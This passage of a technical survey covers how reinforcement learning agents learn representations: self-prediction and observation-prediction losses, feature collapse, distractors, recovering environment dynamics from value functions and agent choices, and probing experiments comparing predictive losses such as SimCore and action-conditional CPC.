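The expression in brackets in the second equation removes the part of the change that the existing features can express. The rest is orthogonal to all of them, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant and the features can rotate but can't shrink or merge. Tang and colleagues first proved this in 2022. Ni and colleagues extended the proof to encoders that read recent history, to predictors that receive the action, and to targets from a running average of the encoder, as in SPR.

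A feature can keep its length and still become useless. Suppose the chain has one feature with values (1, 0). The expected next values are (0.9, 0.1), and the best predictor is F = 0.9, which predicts (0.9, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 0.1). The feature changes in the direction 0.9 × (0, 0.1) = (0, 0.09), and it keeps changing until it is about 0.71 in both states. It then has its original length but no longer distinguishes the two states. Two independent features would preserve the distinction because they would stay independent.

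The result is similar with k features in a larger environment. Tang and colleagues showed that the features converge to a space spanned by eigenvectors of P^π if each transition is as likely as its reverse. Voelcker and colleagues instead assumed that the eigenvalues are real and positive, and found that any solution other than the top k eigenvectors is unstable. They also point out that learning value functions for many different rewards leads to the same features under slightly different conditions. So in the linear model, self-prediction and a large set of general value functions have much the same effect.

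### Adding actions to the predictor

These results apply to transitions averaged over the policy. Conditioning on actions can reveal distinctions between states that are lost in the average. For example, if an agent in a two-state environment chooses "stay" or "switch" with equal probability, both states are equally likely to come next, so P^π has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The current state helps to predict the next one only when the action is known.

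A predictor that receives the action can use a different matrix for each action. If the feature is again +1 in one state and −1 in the other, the predictor multiplies it by 1 for "stay" and by −1 for "switch", which gives the correct next value every time. The difference between the states is now fully predictable, so the loss favors an encoder that represents it.

The theorem by Ni and colleagues does not cover this case. Their linear predictor adds a fixed amount for each action, and no fixed amount turns both +1 into −1 and −1 into +1. SPR's transition model is a nonlinear network and could learn the rule, but the proof does not apply to it.

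Their experiments suggest that the main conclusion holds more widely. On simulated robots, they gave the encoder 50 features and measured how many independent directions the features spanned. When gradients flowed through the targets, this number fell well below 50 and the agents earned less reward. Stop-gradients reduced the problem.

On 20 MiniGrid tasks, which are small grid worlds with partial observation and sparse reward, only running-average targets preserved the number of directions. Targets from the current encoder with a stop-gradient lost some directions, but fewer than targets without a stop-gradient. The linear theory treats running-average and stop-gradient targets alike, so it does not explain this difference. The agent trained on reward alone also lost directions, in line with Lyle and Rowland's analysis of sparse reward.

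### Distractors and limited capacity

Predicting observations rules out a constant representation, because the targets come from outside the network. In the linear model of Voelcker and colleagues, this loss leads to the top k singular vectors of P^π, which give the best approximation of the matrix possible with k features. These are the same as the top eigenvectors if every transition is as likely as its reverse, but can otherwise differ. Earlier work had shown that singular vectors are the best features when the reward could be anything. On this analysis, observation prediction should be the better way to train an encoder from a single loss without reward.

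A distractor can spoil both kinds of features. Voelcker and colleagues model it as a second process that runs alongside the task without interacting with it or affecting reward. Each eigenvalue of the combined environment is the product of one eigenvalue from the task and one from the distractor.

Suppose the two-state chain is a robot's position, and a lamp keeps its colour with probability 0.95. The lamp's eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9, so the combined eigenvalues are:

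| Feature | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Lamp colour | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Robot's position | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Whether position and colour match | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

An encoder with room for two features will learn the constant and the lamp. If the robot's reward depends on its position, these features can represent only the average value. Transitions in this example are as likely as their reverses, so self-prediction and observation prediction both lead to these features when used alone. A third feature would solve the problem, so the distractor does harm by taking up limited capacity.

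The two losses differ once the agent also learns values. Suppose the value loss moves the two features to the constant and the robot's position. The current position exactly predicts its own average next value, so the self-prediction loss is still zero. The observation loss is the sum of the squared omitted singular values, which equal the eigenvalues here, so it rises from 0.8² + 0.72² = 1.16 to 0.9² + 0.72² = 1.33. The best compromise between the value loss and the observation loss therefore keeps some of the lamp's state in the features, and the values stay inaccurate.

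Voelcker and colleagues prove both halves of this comparison for a fixed policy. If representing the reward takes no more eigenvectors than there are features, self-prediction combined with value learning has a solution with no value error. If any of those eigenvectors lie outside the space of the top singular vectors, observation prediction combined with value learning can't reach the lowest possible value error. They left open whether training with self-prediction reaches the accurate solution, which is a significant gap because self-prediction by itself still favors learning about the lamp.

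Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs of each agent. When added to the reward loss, self-prediction did better than observation prediction in three of the five games. When only the extra loss trained the encoder, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction learned nothing useful in several games. Both results fit the theory. But on Seaquest, observation prediction did much better alone than with the reward loss. They note that Seaquest has the sparsest rewards of the five, so features learned purely from transitions may be more useful there.

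Other predictions of the linear model did less well. Scrambling the observations with an invertible matrix shouldn't affect what self-prediction converges to, but in practice it hurt every agent badly. Self-prediction recovered more of the lost performance in only two games. When the researchers added two copies of the game Freeway to the screen as a structured distractor, no loss had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

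Ni and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-prediction on simulated robots with up to 256 extra inputs of random noise. As they added noise, performance fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction. The linear model doesn't explain this, because noise that is fresh at every step has an eigenvalue of 0 and so shouldn't displace anything from the representation. A more likely reason is that some of the network's training was wasted on noise it couldn't predict. Surprisingly, the agent trained only on reward did even worse, although it never had to predict the noise.

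The order was different on MiniGrid, where observations are clean and rewards are sparse. Observation prediction did best on average, followed by self-prediction and then reward alone. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that, for one algorithm, a self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The ranking of these losses therefore seems to depend on the environment.

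### A theorem for combined losses

A model can also avoid collapse without a stop-gradient. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a joint-embedding model that learns by self-prediction and lets gradients flow through its targets. To keep the representations distinct, the model has a second head that predicts some function p of the current observation, such as the reward.

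Their theorem applies to deterministic environments. Two observations count as different if p differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions was taken from each. If both losses reach zero, any two observations that differ in this sense must have different representations.

The proof works backwards from states with different rewards. In one example, images contain zero to eight objects, each action adds or removes one, and the reward is 1 only when there are exactly four. Images with three and four objects have different rewards, so they must have different representations for the reward head to predict both correctly. Images with two and three objects have the same reward, but they must also have different representations. If they shared one, the model would predict the same result for adding an object to either, even though the resulting images, with three and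 four objects, must have different representations. Repeating the argument shows that all nine counts must have different representations.

Yu and colleagues ran this experiment on data from random actions:

| Losses that trained the encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction and reward | nine clusters, one for each count |
| Reward only | three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Self-prediction only | one cluster |
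| Self-prediction and 256 random functions of the image | images kept apart, but not organised by count |

A decoder could not recover the objects' colour, shape or position from the representation trained with both losses, but with the random functions it recovered position and some of the colour and shape. The second head therefore determined which facts the encoder kept, and self-prediction added everything that would affect p later.

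This is some of the clearest evidence that a predictive loss can add knowledge of the dynamics to what reward provides. But unlike a typical reward-only agent, the reward-only version predicted just the immediate reward and learned no long-run values, so its training did not require it to represent how far an image was from four objects. A value function would probably have produced finer distinctions. The reward-only version also needed a much lower learning rate to converge.

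The theorem doesn't require equivalent observations to share a representation, and in training the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs. Yu and colleagues made their plots at the point where the clusters were most compact. A version of the theorem for finite data covers only the differences that the recorded actions reveal. Distinct representations may also differ only slightly or in a complicated way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can tell them apart.

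### A check on deep networks

Linear probes on deep networks have given mixed results. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies from images, using self-prediction, observation prediction, or both. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to predict the body's true physical state, such as its joint positions. To make the comparison fairer, they averaged the results over data collected by all three agents.

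The table gives the probes' errors for the two versions with a single predictive loss, so lower numbers are better:

| Task | Current state, self-prediction | Current state, observation prediction | Next state, self-prediction | Next state, observation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 0.803 | 0.984 | 1.053 | 0.908 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.666 | 1.119 | 1.193 | 1.142 |
| Four-legged body, walking | 0.563 | 1.848 | 1.189 | 1.088 |
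| Cheetah, running | 0.040 | 3.729 | 1.541 | 1.587 |

Self-prediction made the current state much easier to read on all four tasks. Observation prediction had lower error for the next state on three of them, but the confidence intervals are clearly separate only on the dog task.

The ordering by Ni and colleagues does not guarantee that observation prediction will do at least as well as self-prediction on the current state. Their theorem concerns what a representation contains when the losses reach their minimum, while a linear probe measures how easily a simple model can read it from a network that is still imperfect. The layer each loss attaches to may also matter. The current-state probe read the layer whose future values self-prediction has to match, while the next-state probe read a later layer, which also receives the action and feeds directly into the observation decoder.

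Both versions also learned values and predicted short-term rewards. Liu and colleagues didn't probe an agent with neither predictive loss, so their results compare the two losses with each other but not with reward alone.

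## Proofs that value functions can determine the environment's dynamics

The value of an action depends on where the action leads, so an agent's values carry some information about the environment's dynamics. If they carry enough, one can recover the transition probabilities from the values, even if the agent was never trained to predict the next state. Several recent proofs establish when this is possible, which depends mainly on how many different rewards or goals the agent has learned about.

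### Value equivalence

Suppose an action can lead to three states. A state's worth is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value from there on. If the three worths are 0, 1 and 2, and the action's value is 1, the action may lead to the second state every time, or to the first and third states with probability 0.5 each, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Any mixture of these two cases also gives a value of 1, so the value doesn't determine the transition probabilities.

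A second cumulant can distinguish the two cases. If the three states are worth 0, 1 and 0 under that cumulant, the action's value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the other. The two cumulants together also identify mixtures of these cases. If the action's value under the second cumulant is 0.4, the second state has probability 0.4, and the value under the first cumulant then implies that the other two states each have probability 0.3.

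Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this ambiguity a general definition. A model here is a reward function together with a set of transition probabilities. For any policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the model gives a one-step update:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

The policy supplies the action a and the model supplies the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set.

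Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. Suppose the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, and the reward is known. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave the transition probabilities with at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions. When m = |A| and k = |S|, only the true dynamics remain. With fewer policies than actions, no number of functions is enough, because the effects of some actions never appear separately. (The opening example needed only two functions for three states because the probabilities must also sum to 1, which supplies a third equation.)

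Grimm and colleagues regard value equivalence as an advantage because a planning agent with a small model should use its capacity for whatever affects values. They argue that this helps explain MuZero's success. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise treats it as an advantage that a model can leave out aspects of the environment that don't matter for the task. But this freedom to leave things out is an obstacle for anyone who wants to recover the dynamics from an agent's values.

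### Working backwards from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved conditions under which the obstacle disappears. They study agents that learn values for several goals, each with its own reward function and policy. In Horde's terms, each goal is a general value function with its own cumulant. The method requires the agent's values Q, its policies and the reward functions. The worth of state s′ for goal g is

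M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

and an action's value is the average worth of the states it can lead to:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g) = Q(s, a, g), summed over s′

Each goal gives one such equation. If M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, the equations for one state and action become

M·P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

Here P(s, a) is the unknown list of probabilities. In the opening example, the rows of M are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0). If both values are 1, the only probabilities that fit are (0, 1, 0).

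Letcher and colleagues solve these equations with a method they call P-learning. Whereas Q-learning fits values to observed transitions, P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the transitions:

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

Suppose P-learning starts by guessing a probability of one third for each state and has only the first cumulant. This guess gives a value of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, which is already correct, so P-learning never changes the probabilities. With both cumulants, the same guess also gives a value of 1/3 for the second cumulant. If that cumulant's true value is 1, P-learning raises the second state's probability.

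In general, the method converges to

P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has, and P₀ is the initial guess. The second term is whatever part of the guess the values can't correct. It vanishes if the columns of M are linearly independent. The basic update doesn't keep the probabilities positive or make them sum to 1, so in practice the model's output layer or an extra step enforces this.

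### How many rewards are enough

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state, so the action's value must equal that state's worth. In the five-square corridor with a charger on square 5, squares 1 to 5 are worth 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for a robot that always goes right. If the robot's value for going left from square 3 is 0.729, that action must lead to square 2. One reward is enough here because no two squares have the same worth.

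The earlier variant with a second charger on square 1 creates ties. Squares 2 and 4 are both worth 0.9, so going left and going right from square 3 have the same value, and we can't tell from the values which action leads where. If the new charger gives a reward of 0.95 instead of 1, square 2 is worth 0.855 and the ambiguity disappears. Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite deterministic environments, rewards drawn at random from a continuous range produce ties with probability zero. Designers usually choose rewards like 0 and 1, which often produce ties, but adding a little random noise to each state's reward breaks them.

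Even without exact ties, recovery can fail if the agent's values are inaccurate. If the two closest worths differ by Δ, the proof guarantees perfect recovery when every error in Q is below Δ/(2(1 + γ|A|)). In the corridor with one charger, Δ is 0.073, so the guarantee holds for errors below about 0.013. In the worst case, no method can succeed once the errors reach Δ/2.

In a stochastic environment, there is an unknown probability for every possible next state, and each reward supplies only one equation. The number of rewards needed therefore depends on how many outcomes an action can have. In finite environments, these numbers suffice for almost every choice of rewards:

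| What one knows about the environment | Rewards that suffice |
|---|---|
| Each action has one certain outcome | 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible outcomes, and one knows which | N − 1 |
| Each action has at most N possible outcomes, but one doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Nothing about the outcomes | the number of states |

A natural choice for the last row is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. With γ = 0, these values are the transition probabilities, as in the general value functions that express one-step dynamics. Letcher and colleagues show that longer-horizon values nearly always determine the dynamics too. In one exception, a three-state world with specially chosen policies, recovery fails only when γ is exactly 1/√2. There are no exceptions when all the predictions assume the same policy.

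These results require a value for every action in every state, so predictions about a single behaviour, like those of Modayil and colleagues' wall-following robot, aren't enough.

### Why more policies and horizons don't help

Letcher and colleagues prove that the value functions for a single reward, even over many horizons and under many policies, do not in general determine the environment's dynamics.

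The counterexample has a starting state and three states that the agent can never leave. For example, a robot could start in a lobby connected to three rooms that give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 on every step. One action in the lobby leaves the robot there with probability 0.4 and sends it to each room with probability 0.2. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the rooms have values of 0, 10 and 20, and with γ = 0.5 they have values of 0, 2 and 4. Changing the discount scales all three values by the same factor, and changing the policy doesn't affect them because the robot's actions make no difference inside the rooms.

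If the probabilities of the rooms change to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the average payment from this action is still 0.6, so every value stays the same for every policy and every discount. The same problem arises with any other payments, because the three probabilities only need to have the right total and give the right average payment. That leaves at least one of them free, so no single reward function determines this environment's dynamics.

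Letcher and colleagues mention Horde as a system that learns about many horizons and policies, and the result applies to a Horde whose demons all share one cumulant. Lyle and Rowland's analysis of features is consistent with this, since value heads that differed only in discount or policy added little. The counterexample doesn't apply to a Horde with many cumulants, such as the robot that learned about 53 sensors under five policies, but that robot still wouldn't meet the general condition for recovery because its environment has far more than 53 states.

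For auxiliary losses, this suggests that new cumulants add more information about the dynamics than new horizons do. UNREAL's pixel control has a suitable form, with 400 cumulants and a value for every action. But in a deterministic world, a single reward without ties is enough in principle, so an agent's values may determine the dynamics without auxiliary predictions.

### Models extracted from trained agents

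Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They used a form of Q-learning to train agents to move the fingertip to four positions: above, below, left and right of the centre. The reward was 1 near the target and 0 elsewhere. P-learning then used the values for those four goals to extract a model of how the joint angles and speeds change.

The values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model's error was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The model can be accurate despite poor values because P-learning compares the agent's values with one another, not with the true values. If all the estimates in a region without reward are 10% too high, an action's value still equals the discounted value of the state it leads to, so the correct next state still matches the action's value. Temporal-difference training pushes the values towards this consistency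 on real transitions, even while they are inaccurate.

The model had to predict four quantities (two angles and two speeds) and had four goals, which gave it four equations. This match is also suggestive, but the theorem for this kind of environment assumes goals that cover the whole state space, and four fingertip positions don't.

Two details of the method make the result less surprising. P-learning started from a model that predicts almost no change, which may already have a low error because the arm moves only slightly in one time step. The agents also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels past attempts as attempts at other goals. It usually takes these goals from positions the arm reached, so the network may have trained on many more than four goals.

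A planning test gives stronger evidence, because a model that predicts no change would be useless for planning. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, then tested them in the real simulation. The policies were close to optimal on three tasks: stretching the arm twice as far as any training goal, reaching a particular pair of joint angles, and reaching a particular pair of joint speeds, even though the training rewards had never depended on speed.

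Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, with ten runs each, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98. Network size could account for much of this, because a larger network can fit all its values better, so the correlation doesn't show that more accurate models improved the agents' performance.

In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The model extracted from an agent trained on four position goals had an error of 6.7 × 10⁻³, and policies trained inside it also did well on new goals. A second agent was trained on four speed goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. But the two models share nearly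 all their errors, and those errors probably come from something else they have in common, such as the extraction method or its starting point.

They tested stochastic dynamics in FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares:

- With deterministic moves, one goal with random noise in its reward was enough to recover the dynamics exactly.
- When wind pushed the agent off course half the time, four goals were enough for policies within about 1% of the best return. The method knew in advance that each move ends on the same square or one of its four neighbours, so four is the number that the theory predicts.
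- When four squares teleported the agent to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals brought the policies within about 0.1% of the best return, although the general guarantee requires 68.

All of these environments were small and fully observed. The results are good evidence that values can determine dynamics in practice, but the problem is much harder for an Atari agent that learns from a single score and sees only part of the game's state.

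### Recovering a model from choices alone

An agent that doesn't learn values still makes choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent also determine the dynamics. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, fixed dynamics and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
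- the agent sees the whole state, accepts goals as input and chooses its actions without randomness;
- goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences;
- for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses an agent's choices between two goals to estimate a transition probability. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.3, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent first presses a green button, which commits it to aiming for at most k successes, or a red button, which commits it to aiming for more than k. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so a good agent presses red when k is 2. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so it presses green when k is 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the lever works about three times in ten.

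The error of the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.105, and raising n to 201 halves it. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, with the original n and δ, the bound is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so the agent may be competent without having learned about that event.

This bound is useless when n is 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals must all be met on the next step doesn't need a model of the dynamics. They construct such an agent that makes optimal choices whatever the transition probability is, so its choices can't reveal that probability.

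The experiments used a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This follows only if "model" means information recoverable from the policy. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent trained on one fixed reward, because such an agent can't be offered the bets used in the proof.

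### Extensions in 2026

Later papers relax these assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a family of goals. Here too, the error bound tightens with goal depth, and an agent with depth-one goals does not need an accurate model. The recovered model predicts what each action would do, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

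*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. Beyond that limit, an agent could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that bets between two sequences of subgoals are enough for deterministic agents. This greatly reduces the number of goals they must master, and the error falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

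The extension to partial observation is the most relevant to agents with a hidden state, but it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals refer to the environment's true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the bet is settled. That choice depends on the transition probability, but the agent never has to work out which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could see nothing wouldn't need to know the environment's dynamics at all.

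In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent meets the original assumption. They prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions from only the current state and goal will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate for some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the possible success rate on each subgoal achieves only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of it on a chain of 100. This weakens the original argument that greater depth can make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate, because δ may rise with n.

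Their alternative deals with one transition at a time. The agent only has to do well on goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition's probability and no other. For δ below 1/2, the error is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, n = 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the earlier one. The agent doesn't have to know the rest of the environment, which is a much more realistic assumption. Lu and colleagues prove that a model built from the agent's behaviour can't be guaranteed to match the true dynamics outside the certified transitions. Their certification procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

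### Recoverable and decodable dynamics

These proofs are about what one can compute from an agent's outputs in many situations, while a probe reads one layer at one moment. On square 3 of the corridor, the robot's hidden state may contain its value for going left, 0.729. P-learning concludes that left leads to square 2 by comparing this number with the worth of square 2. The network computes that worth only when its input is square 2, so neither hidden state has to contain the comparison.

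P-learning would work just as well on a table of values, which has no hidden layers. It would also work on a network with random, fixed hidden layers, if the value heads could learn accurate values from those features. The dynamics would then be recoverable from the values, but, as with Horde's fixed features, training would not have made them any more decodable from the hidden layers.

The gap is even wider for a policy. Richens and colleagues' environment of 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. If each takes about 50 bets to estimate, the full model has to be recovered from about 100,000 separate choices. They note that their method recovers the model from the agent's policy, not its activations, and that they don't prove the agent uses the model to plan.

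A probe can also sometimes decode dynamics from an agent's hidden layers when they can't be recovered from its values. Value equivalence limits what can be inferred from the values, but hidden layers can contain information that the outputs don't need. With two equal chargers, the corridor robot's values don't show where left and right lead from square 3. If the hidden state identifies the current square, a probe could still predict the next one, because it can learn from labelled examples that left from 3 leads to 2. The probe may then have learned the rule from those examples rather than from the agent. Richens and colleagues mention another possibility, that an agent has learned a good model but plans badly with it. Its choices may then not show knowledge that a probe would find.

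The proofs don't identify which loss supplied the information either. The equation M·P(s, a) = Q(s, a) uses only the learned values, so P-learning extracts the same model from any two networks with the same values, even if an auxiliary loss shaped the hidden layers of one and the other learned only from reward. The Reacher agents learned from rewards without a separate loss for predicting the next state, so they are evidence that reward can put the dynamics into an agent's values. Probing networks trained with and without that loss could test whether reward also makes the dynamics readable from a hidden layer, and whether an auxiliary loss makes them easier to read.

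## Decoding experiments on agents with and without predictive losses

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) compared agents that explored a furnished room in a 3D simulation. One agent learned only from reward, and two also learned to predict what they would see, each with a different predictive loss. They tested whether a probe could answer questions such as "What shape is the red object?" from each agent's hidden state. One predictive loss greatly improved the probe's accuracy, while the other had almost no effect.

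### Two losses that look many steps ahead

Both losses use a second recurrent network, the simulation network. It starts from the agent's hidden state at time t and then receives the actions the agent went on to take, but none of the later observations. After k steps, its simulated state s_k should reflect where those actions led.

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, introduced action-conditional CPC. As in basic CPC, the network learns to tell the real future from a false one. A small classifier receives s_k together with the encoded frame that really came k steps later, and should output a probability p⁺ close to 1. It also receives s_k together with a frame drawn at random from the training data, and should output a probability p⁻ close to 0. The loss is

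L = −log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻)

A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1.39, and one that outputs 0.9 for positive examples and 0.1 for negative ones has a loss of 0.21. Supplying the actions makes the task more precise, because what the agent sees 30 steps later depends on which way it turned.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, introduced SimCore, which predicts the future frame itself. The simulated state feeds a generative model that assigns a probability to every possible image, and the loss is low when the frame that really came was a likely one:

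L = −log p(x_{t+k} | s_k)

A network that outputs a single predicted image can at best learn the average of the possible futures, whereas a generative model can assign high probability to several different futures.

In theory, predicting one step ahead is enough, because if the hidden state always gives the right probabilities for the next frame, one can chain these predictions to get the whole future. Gregor and colleagues argue that this fails in practice because consecutive frames are so similar. The last few frames already show nearly everything in the next one, so older memories barely affect the loss and receive almost no gradient. Older memories matter more for predicting a distant frame, such as the view after the agent has turned around. The overshoot length is the largest number of steps the network simulates.

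### Questions about a furnished room

Das and colleagues filled an L-shaped room with objects of 50 types, such as chairs, teddy bears and helicopters, in 10 colours. The objects and their positions changed in every episode, which lasted 900 steps. The agent saw the room in first person and received a reward of 1 for its first visit to each object. Once it had visited them all, the rewards became available again. The reward encouraged the agent to see everything in the room, but it didn't depend on what the objects were.

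All the agents had the same kind of convolutional network and LSTM. The two predictive agents also had a simulation network that predicted up to 16 steps ahead. The probe was another LSTM, which started from the agent's hidden state, took the question as input and produced a one-word answer. A stop-gradient kept the probe's training from changing the agent. Das and colleagues scored the answers at the last step of the episode, when the object the question was about might be out of sight, so the probe often had to rely on the agent's memory.

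Two further agents put the results in context. A question-only baseline received blank images, which shows how far guessing can go. For the last agent, Das and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, so the questions themselves trained the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Question | Question-only | Reward-only | Action-conditional CPC | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
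|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |
| Shape of the object with a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of the object with a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is a given shape present? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects with a given shape | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of objects with a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are two numbers equal? (two versions) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
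| Shape of the object near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of the object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

Although the questions never affected SimCore's network, it scored on average 31 percentage points above guessing, compared with 34 for the agent trained on the questions. This somewhat overstates how close SimCore came, because the other agent's average was lowered by poor results at saying whether an object was present. That agent may have struggled because it had to learn so many tasks at once. On shapes, SimCore was well behind it (72% against 96%).

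The reward-only agent did no better than guessing on questions about shape and colour, but it beat guessing by 10 and 14 points on the two counting questions. Das and colleagues don't explain this. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so the pattern of rewards may have revealed roughly how full the room was.

Poor exploration can't explain these failures. All the agents that could see visited every object more than once, so the reward-only agent had seen what it needed to answer. A weak probe doesn't seem to be the reason either. When Das and colleagues increased the number of computation steps in the probe from 1, SimCore's accuracy rose until about 12 steps and then fell, while the reward-only agent's stayed at chance throughout.

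They also checked whether the probe had merely memorised particular objects. In one test, its training questions never had "blue table" as the answer, though they included blue cars and green tables. The probe still did far better than chance on such unseen combinations when it used SimCore's hidden state. The main result also held with the same settings in a second environment, a DeepMind Lab room with six objects.

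### Alternative explanations for the SimCore result

The comparison is strong evidence that the SimCore loss caused the hidden state to encode this information. The reward-only agent had the same architecture and reward, and the gaps of about 70 points on shape and colour are far larger than the variation between the three training runs.

The main rival explanation is that the agents behaved differently. Both predictive agents earned more reward than the reward-only agent, so they may have seen the objects more often or from better angles. But one of them, the CPC agent, still answered at chance, so better exploration alone is unlikely to explain SimCore's advantage. Running all the networks on the same recorded episodes would be a stricter test.

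The probe also leaves some room for doubt, because Das and colleagues tracked its accuracy during training, while the hidden state it read was still changing. A reward-only agent might also store object identities in a form that no version of this probe could extract. But the same probe worked very well on SimCore, so any such information must at least have been much less accessible.

A bigger gap is that the published settings give no weight for either auxiliary loss. SimCore's loss covers all 20,736 colour values in a 96 × 72 image, while CPC's covers two yes-or-no decisions, so SimCore may have sent much larger gradients into the shared layers. Das and colleagues tried several versions of CPC, varying the number of negative samples, where they came from and how many steps the network predicted, but none answered better than chance. Even so, part of the difference between SimCore and CPC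 could reflect how strongly each loss influenced the network.

The choice of reward also limits what the experiment can show. A red chair and a blue helicopter in the same place were worth the same to the agent, so the task made them value-equivalent, and neither the agent's values nor its policy had to distinguish them. The experiment shows that agents can learn facts irrelevant to reward through generative prediction, but not that they fail to learn relevant facts from reward alone. Rewarding only visits to red objects would have tested whether they learn color when reward depends on it.

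### Why CPC captures position but not objects

CPC's poor result in the furnished room is surprising because Guo and colleagues had found that it captures an agent's position well. Their networks learned from the experience of a policy that chose actions at random, and no reward was involved. A probe with two hidden layers then predicted the agent's position and direction, given where it had started. The table shows the probe's losses in two DeepMind Lab environments, a maze and a hilly landscape (lower is better):

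| Training loss | Maze, agent's position | Landscape, agent's position | Maze, objects' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction | 0.178 | 1.831 | 0.322 |
| CPC without actions, up to 30 steps | 0.244 | 2.280 | 0.325 |
| Action-conditional CPC, 1 step | 0.638 | 3.348 | 0.323 |
| Action-conditional CPC, up to 30 steps | 0.182 | 1.589 | 0.323 |

A loss of 0.182 corresponds to giving the correct combination of position and direction, out of 200, a probability of about 0.83. Predicting only one step ahead lowers this to 0.53. In the landscape, which has 400 combinations, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.04. Providing the actions helped in three of the four environments that Guo and colleagues tested. Each figure comes from only two training runs. There was also no untrained network for comparison, so the figures don't show how much of the position information came from learning.

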